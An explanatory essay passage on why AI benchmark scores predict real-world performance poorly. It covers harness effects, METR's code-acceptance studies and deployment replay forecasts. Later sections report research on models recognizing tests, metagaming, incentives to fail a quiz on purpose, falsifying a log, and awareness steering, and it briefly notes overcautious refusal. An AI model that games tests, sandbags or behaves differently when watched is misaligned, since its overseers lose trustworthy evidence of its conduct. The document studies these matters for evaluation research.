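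Correlations between tests are easier to find. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* reports an average correlation of .73 among 12 tests, ranging from .35 to .99. As with Robertson and Kandola's assessment centers, agreement between two tests doesn't show how either relates to ordinary work. The average also depends on which models the researchers included, because a mixture of small and large models varies widely in ability, which raises the correlation. A buyer usually compares only a few of the best models. If those models' scores spread three-tenths as widely as the whole group's, the range restriction formula reduces .73 to .31.

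A correlation between test scores and performance in use isn't enough to predict how often one system will succeed. Even if the correlation were perfect, every system could do 20 points worse in use than in the test. The prediction depends on whether the test tasks resemble the real ones. Suppose a system solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. It will score 65% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 80% in an office where four tasks in five are easy. This difference doesn't come from a change in effort or awareness, and someone who knew the office's mix of easy and hard tasks could have predicted the 80% from the test results.

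Burden (2024) recommends this approach in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. He argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction, and that testers should work out how success depends on a task's demands instead of reporting a raw success rate. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adds the practical reason that a weaker system with predictable failures may be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because its users know when to check its work. The paper also argues that tests before release often fail to predict real-world performance. This is also the conclusion of the argument from workers, but the paper gives different reasons for it, including that organizations can test only a fraction of the tasks a system will be given.

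A tester also has to decide what counts as the system. *Work Agents* (2026) warns that measured performance depends jointly on the model, its tools, its environment and how someone checks the result. A test of a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how well a product works once it adds filters and a search engine. Similarly, a cashier's measured performance may depend on whether the store has baggers.

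Whether a test catches a rare failure depends mostly on the number of runs. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 representative runs has a 99% chance of missing the failure, while ten million uses will produce about 100 cases. If a test of n independent runs finds no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that limit is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit applies even if the system behaves exactly the same way in testing and in use.

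Testers try to get around this by *red-teaming*, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behavior. Red-teaming can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it can't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the prompts are not a sample of what users ask. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how behavior changes over a safe range of conditions and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. They acknowledge that the theory this requires doesn't exist yet. Extrapolation also wouldn't catch every problem. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that some capabilities may appear only after wide deployment, when a system interacts with millions of people and with other AI systems.

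### Objections to borrowing from research on people

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) object to interpreting an AI system's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait. Psychologists choose the questions and work out the scoring from the answers of a particular population, which doesn't include language models. The researchers compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

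Sühr and colleagues' best example is a Big Five questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. To catch people who agree with everything, it balances statements such as "I am outgoing" against opposites such as "I am quiet", which are scored in reverse. A model that strongly agrees with both gets a 5 and a 1, for an average of 3. Human averages on the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks like an ordinary person even though it gave the same answer every time. They report that some fairly large models seem to do this.

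They ask researchers to check for *measurement invariance*, which means that a question measures the same thing in both groups. In the usual model,

answer = α + λ × trait + error

where α is the question's starting level and λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Scores are comparable between people and AI systems only if α and λ are about the same for both.

The objection to giving human tests to machines doesn't strictly apply to the argument from workers, which relies on a correlation instead. But a correlation is even less likely to transfer than a questionnaire. The correlation of .42 depends on how much workers differ in skill and effort, on their shifts and equipment, and on how they react to a supervisor. It would change in another group of workers, and there is no reason to expect the same figure among language models, which differ from one another in other ways and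 for other reasons.

Burden is more favorable to borrowing and thinks AI evaluation should learn from the cognitive sciences. He separates whether a test works on a new kind of subject from whether its results hold outside the laboratory. A dog illustrates the first problem, since it has some intelligence but would score nothing on a written intelligence test. The cashier studies concern the setting rather than the subject, and their design is easier to borrow than their result. The design measures the same activity in both settings, in the same units, and checks how reliable each measure is.

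### A model in which more is not always better

In the theory about workers, more motivation means better performance, but many propensities of AI systems hurt performance when they are either too strong or too weak. A system that is too cautious refuses questions it could have answered, and one that isn't cautious enough makes up answers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a model for such propensities.

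They start from a standard model of capability. With θ for the system's capability, b for the difficulty of the task and a for how sharply success depends on the gap between them, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This curve rises steadily from 0 to 1 as capability increases, and passes .5 where capability equals difficulty. For a propensity, θ is the strength of the tendency, and each task has an *ideal band* with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The system is likely to succeed if θ lies inside the band:

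P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability is about .5 at the limits. If too much of the tendency never does harm, the upper limit goes to infinity and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

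In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the right choice. A reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one the first. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the band for risk aversion at −3 to 1. With a = 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65, which gives:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Probability of choosing correctly |
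|---|---|
| −4 | .17 |
| −3 | .54 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | .90 |
| 1 | .54 |
| 3 | .04 |

The width of the band depends on the stakes. For example, a system might have to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even a slight bias toward red can make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias will.

Models can rank differently on a test and in use even if they don't recognize the test or change their effort. Suppose one model always answers, and gets 80% of answerable questions right and every unanswerable one wrong. A second model declines to answer when unsure, and handles 70% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones correctly. On a test where every question has an answer, the first model scores 80% and the second 70%. If half of users' questions have no answer, the first model handles 40% of them all correctly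 and the second 75%.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 language models on about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They kept the questions easy so that capability would matter little. They used seven prompts to tell each model how strongly to show the tendency, from −3 to +3, and estimated its strength, θ, from the model's choices. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimate correlated at least .90 with the level in the prompt. For introversion, only four of the 12 models reached that correlation. These correlations show that the method detects a tendency induced by a prompt. They are weaker evidence that a model has a settled tendency of its own, although the models did differ without such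 prompts. Llama 3.2, for example, was strongly risk-seeking (θ = −2.79).

The researchers then tried to forecast which questions a model would get right. They started with ratings of each question on 18 kinds of cognitive demand, a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and added the propensity bands. They scored the forecasts by the chance that a question the model got right had a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so guessing would score .50. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, the average score was .67 to .69 without the band for ultracrepidarianism, and adding it raised the score by .016 to .019. On six existing tests not designed around a propensity, adding the bands raised the score by .019 when the forecast was for a test left out of the training data, but by only .0015 otherwise.

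The gain of .019 was small. It was statistically significant (p = .007), but the calculation treats 12 models from four families as independent, which overstates the certainty. The study also used test results to forecast results on another test, rather than performance in actual use. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and when dealing with people or other agents, but they left that for later work.

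In October 2026 Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities. Besides risk aversion, these include the Big Five traits, intrinsic motivation, the need for achievement, altruism and ten values such as security and tradition. They wrote a seven-level scale for each propensity and used the language model GPT-4o to write 8,376 questions. Each question describes a situation with three possible actions and is meant to separate two neighboring levels of the scale. They then used a second model, GPT-5.1, to estimate the band for each question without being given the intended band. The estimates matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level on both for 83.2%.

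The second figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a question built to separate two neighboring levels fails to do so if its label is off by one. Both models also come from OpenAI, so they may share mistakes. The comparison checks only the questions' labels. Romero and colleagues did not estimate any AI system's propensities, so it is unknown whether a score for conscientiousness, say, would predict how a system behaves in use.

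## AI systems in tests and in use: measurements from 2025 and 2026

On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test.

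The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much reasoning Astra does:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
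|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting, which resembles a worker's level of effort, changed Astra's score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about three points with the other harness. More reasoning did not always help with the standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Astra's worst result with OpenAI's features was 34 points better than its best result without them.

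ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. But someone who uses Astra through OpenAI's own software probably has a setup closer to the second harness, so the higher score could be the better guide to ordinary use, at least on tasks like these games.

Scores from different harnesses are a poor basis for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was far ahead either way, but the same mistake could easily reverse the ranking of two closer models.

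### One success or eight

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of independent attempts at a task. In eight attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − .4⁸) but only a 1.7% chance of succeeding every time (.6⁸). The first figure is useful to a mathematician who can recognize a correct proof, but the second matters more to a business that runs the same task every day without checking the results.

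This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A system that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% under both rules. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how consistent a system is, which its average alone does not show.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how reliability falls as tasks get longer. It reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. So a user who needs 80% success can give the model tasks only about a tenth as long as a user who is satisfied with 50%.

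Those horizons apply to METR's test tasks, which are easier than real work in some respects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. Software can score every task, for example, and the model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

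Programming allows a closer comparison, because developers have their own standard for judging code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix real problems in open-source software. Its code passed the project developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study of easier problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, with automated tests that check a model's solutions. METR recruited four *maintainers* (the developers who decide which changes go into a project) from three of those projects to review 296 solutions by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

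The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, and this time accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' solutions that passed the tests.

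METR's error margins understate the uncertainty in the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human solutions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores from older to newer models, but that result nearly disappeared when METR counted only the models that led the field when they were released.

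Test scores and acceptance differed because the tests were a deficient criterion. They left out part of what the maintainers judged, just as items per minute leaves out a cashier's courtesy. Some solutions broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The gap resembles the one between maximum and typical performance, but the model's effort and awareness can't explain it, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same code.

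Deficiency can also affect rankings. GPT-5's solutions had substantially more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models, so a buyer who cares about readable code might choose differently from one who looks only at test scores. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Better prompts might have helped, and the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

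Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write tests to check a particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. METR showed 31 rejected solutions to 27 problems to maintainers, who found a wrongly rejected solution to only one problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that overly strict tests had little effect on METR's comparison.

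Even a reliable measure of accepted code would not show how much time a model saves. In an earlier METR study, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### How well models recognize tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They showed nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, and asked them whether each record came from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records, 413 of them from tests.

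Both studies report the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score .50. The best model in Needham's study scored .83 overall and .95 on records of agents at work. In the newer study, scores ran from .76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to .89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than that company's older ones. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that larger models recognize tests better.

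Li and colleagues identify two problems with such scores. First, the scores depend on which model took part in the real conversations. Every model they tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model was in the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variance in ratings. Second, a question that works well for one model can work badly for another, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some scores by up to .08.

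These scores also measure only whether a model can recognize a test when someone asks. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the model recognizes unprompted, and assume that it answers honestly. Researchers can avoid asking by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with scores above .70. But the classifier may succeed because the two sets of prompts are worded differently, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

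Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared tests with OpenAI's own traffic, using records of GPT-5.2. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each record came from a test, searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that its conduct was being tested, and searched for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work. The replayed conversations in the table are real conversations to which the model wrote a new reply.

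| Source of the record | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

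GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested differed between tests and real use about as much as it could, at least when someone asked the model about it. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named solution.py, seem to explain most of this difference. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

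Unprompted awareness was less common and varied widely between tests. Nearly all of the overall 26.8% rate comes from one sabotage test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 records and had a rate of 44%. In the other 14 tests for deception and sabotage, the rate ranged from 0% to 14%. A developer could therefore learn more by replacing the most recognizable tests than by looking at the average.

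### Does awareness change conduct?

Training can unintentionally increase a model's awareness of being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on a stage in the training of OpenAI's model o3 that rewarded it for solving problems and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of conduct tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned conduct testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on ability tests, so the model had not simply begun to mention conduct testing everywhere.

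Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed up with an experiment on incentives in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They told the model that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would prevent its release. In a second version, they told it that scoring below the threshold would prevent its release. Awareness of the test increased during training only in the first version, where failing on purpose would have helped the model get released. A single figure for awareness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the test seems to reward.

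In their results for the finished model, metagaming and misconduct rose together in one test and fell together in another, so the results don't show that more awareness means better conduct. Between the end of this training stage and the model's release, metagaming in the quiz rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the other test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. However, safety training came between the two measurements and may have changed both rates. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say the model may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming.

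To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers have to change it while keeping the test the same. They can do this by *steering*, which means strengthening or suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity. According to Li and colleagues, three groups, including Anthropic, have found that steering the patterns associated with awareness changes safety-relevant behavior.

When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to awareness of being tested, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the pattern. Misconduct rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If suppressing unrelated patterns doesn't have the same effect, awareness of being tested was improving the model's behavior. These are the only figures at hand, and they come from a secondary source, the Longterm Wiki, so they need to be treated with caution.

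A test of conduct would then have the same weakness as Cronbach's interview with an applicant who is polite for half an hour.

### Test results and real traffic

Researchers can use steering to learn whether awareness affects a model's behavior in a test, but they need records of actual use to learn how it behaves with users. Williams and colleagues published data that allow a small comparison like the one Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli made with cashiers. OpenAI tests each new model on real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The paper gives the results for four successive models in nine categories of forbidden content, and how often those models produced such content for users.

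These are the figures for harassment, and for help with violent crimes. The test figures are percentages of prompts, and the figures for use are cases per 100,000 replies:

| Model | Harassment, test | Harassment, use | Violent crime, test | Violent crime, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 32.0 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 70.4 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 56.0 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
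| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 63.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Rank correlation | | .40 | | −.80 |

GPT-5.4's failure rate for harassment was about 330 times as high on the test as in use. OpenAI picked the test prompts for their difficulty, so this gap is not a fault. But on violent crime, GPT-5 had the best test result of the models and the worst record with users.

For extremism, no model failed any test prompt, although the rate in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Across the other eight categories, the rank correlation between test and use averages about .35. In 29 of the 48 possible comparisons between two models, the one that did worse on the test also did worse in use. In 17 it did better in use, and in two the models tied on the test.

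The resemblance to the .42 found among workers is probably a coincidence. Four models from one company are far too few to estimate a correlation, and some of the rates in use are very imprecise. If each rate comes from about 200,000 conversations, as the paper's sample sizes suggest, self-harm rates of 5.5 and 5.0 per 100,000 represent eleven cases and ten. The test prompts were also much harder than ordinary requests, so the task differed as well as the setting.

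To test a new model without changing the task, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. In 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content had changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. The difficult prompts predicted it correctly seven times, about as often as guessing would.

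They then forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and finalized the forecasts before looking at the results. Across these forecasts and similar ones for two earlier models, predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation must come from some types of misconduct being common in every model and others being rare in all of them. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 gave forecasts that were about as accurate on average. The forecasts from replays were more accurate mainly where behavior had changed a lot, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 such categories.

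The worst forecast was of how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search for information. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, the same kind of problem as timing cashiers on unfamiliar registers.

Replaying is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its commands affect files and websites that have since changed. For coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. A third model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real record 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original code and other records to work from, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

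People outside OpenAI can't see users' private conversations with its models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For each type of misconduct, they ranked the models by their rates in the replays and again by their rates in actual use. The rank correlation averaged .57 across 18 types.

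This is higher than the .35 for difficult prompts, as we would expect if ordinary conversations are a better sample of ordinary use. But the two figures cover different models and categories, so we can't tell from them how much better replays are. The public replays also did much worse on misconduct involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

The same article also reports a correlation of .973 between the rankings of 11 models from several companies on WildChat and on Petri, a tool from Anthropic that creates artificial conversations to provoke misconduct. Neither ranking comes from actual use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect general differences in quality between the models.

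All these comparisons with real use come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it can predict how its models behave. Its researchers did register their main predictions in advance, report that one failed, and correct an error that had favored their method. Outsiders still can't check the figures for actual use without access to the traffic.

### What a cashier study of AI systems would need

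OpenAI's comparisons concern misconduct, so they don't show whether a model that solves more problems in tests also solves more of them for users. To find out, researchers would need to meet the requirements that Sackett and his colleagues set in their study of cashiers: the same task and scoring method in both settings, and reliable measurements from the same period.

A software company could come close by using a random sample of its programmers' requests as the test and having the same reviewers judge the models' solutions in the test and in daily work. It would also have to assign requests to models at random in daily work. If programmers chose the models themselves, they might give the hardest problems to the best model, which would make it look worse than it is.

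The company would have to keep each model's instructions and tools fixed while collecting the data. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misconduct often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions may explain some of that variation. The company should also measure awareness in both settings, as a manipulation check.

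There would still be too few independent models to estimate the correlation precisely. Even with 130 of them, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .42 would run from .27 to .55. The company could more easily study a few models on many types of task, and check whether each model does well for the programmers on the same types of task as in the test. It could use the results to decide which work to give a model, but not which model to buy.
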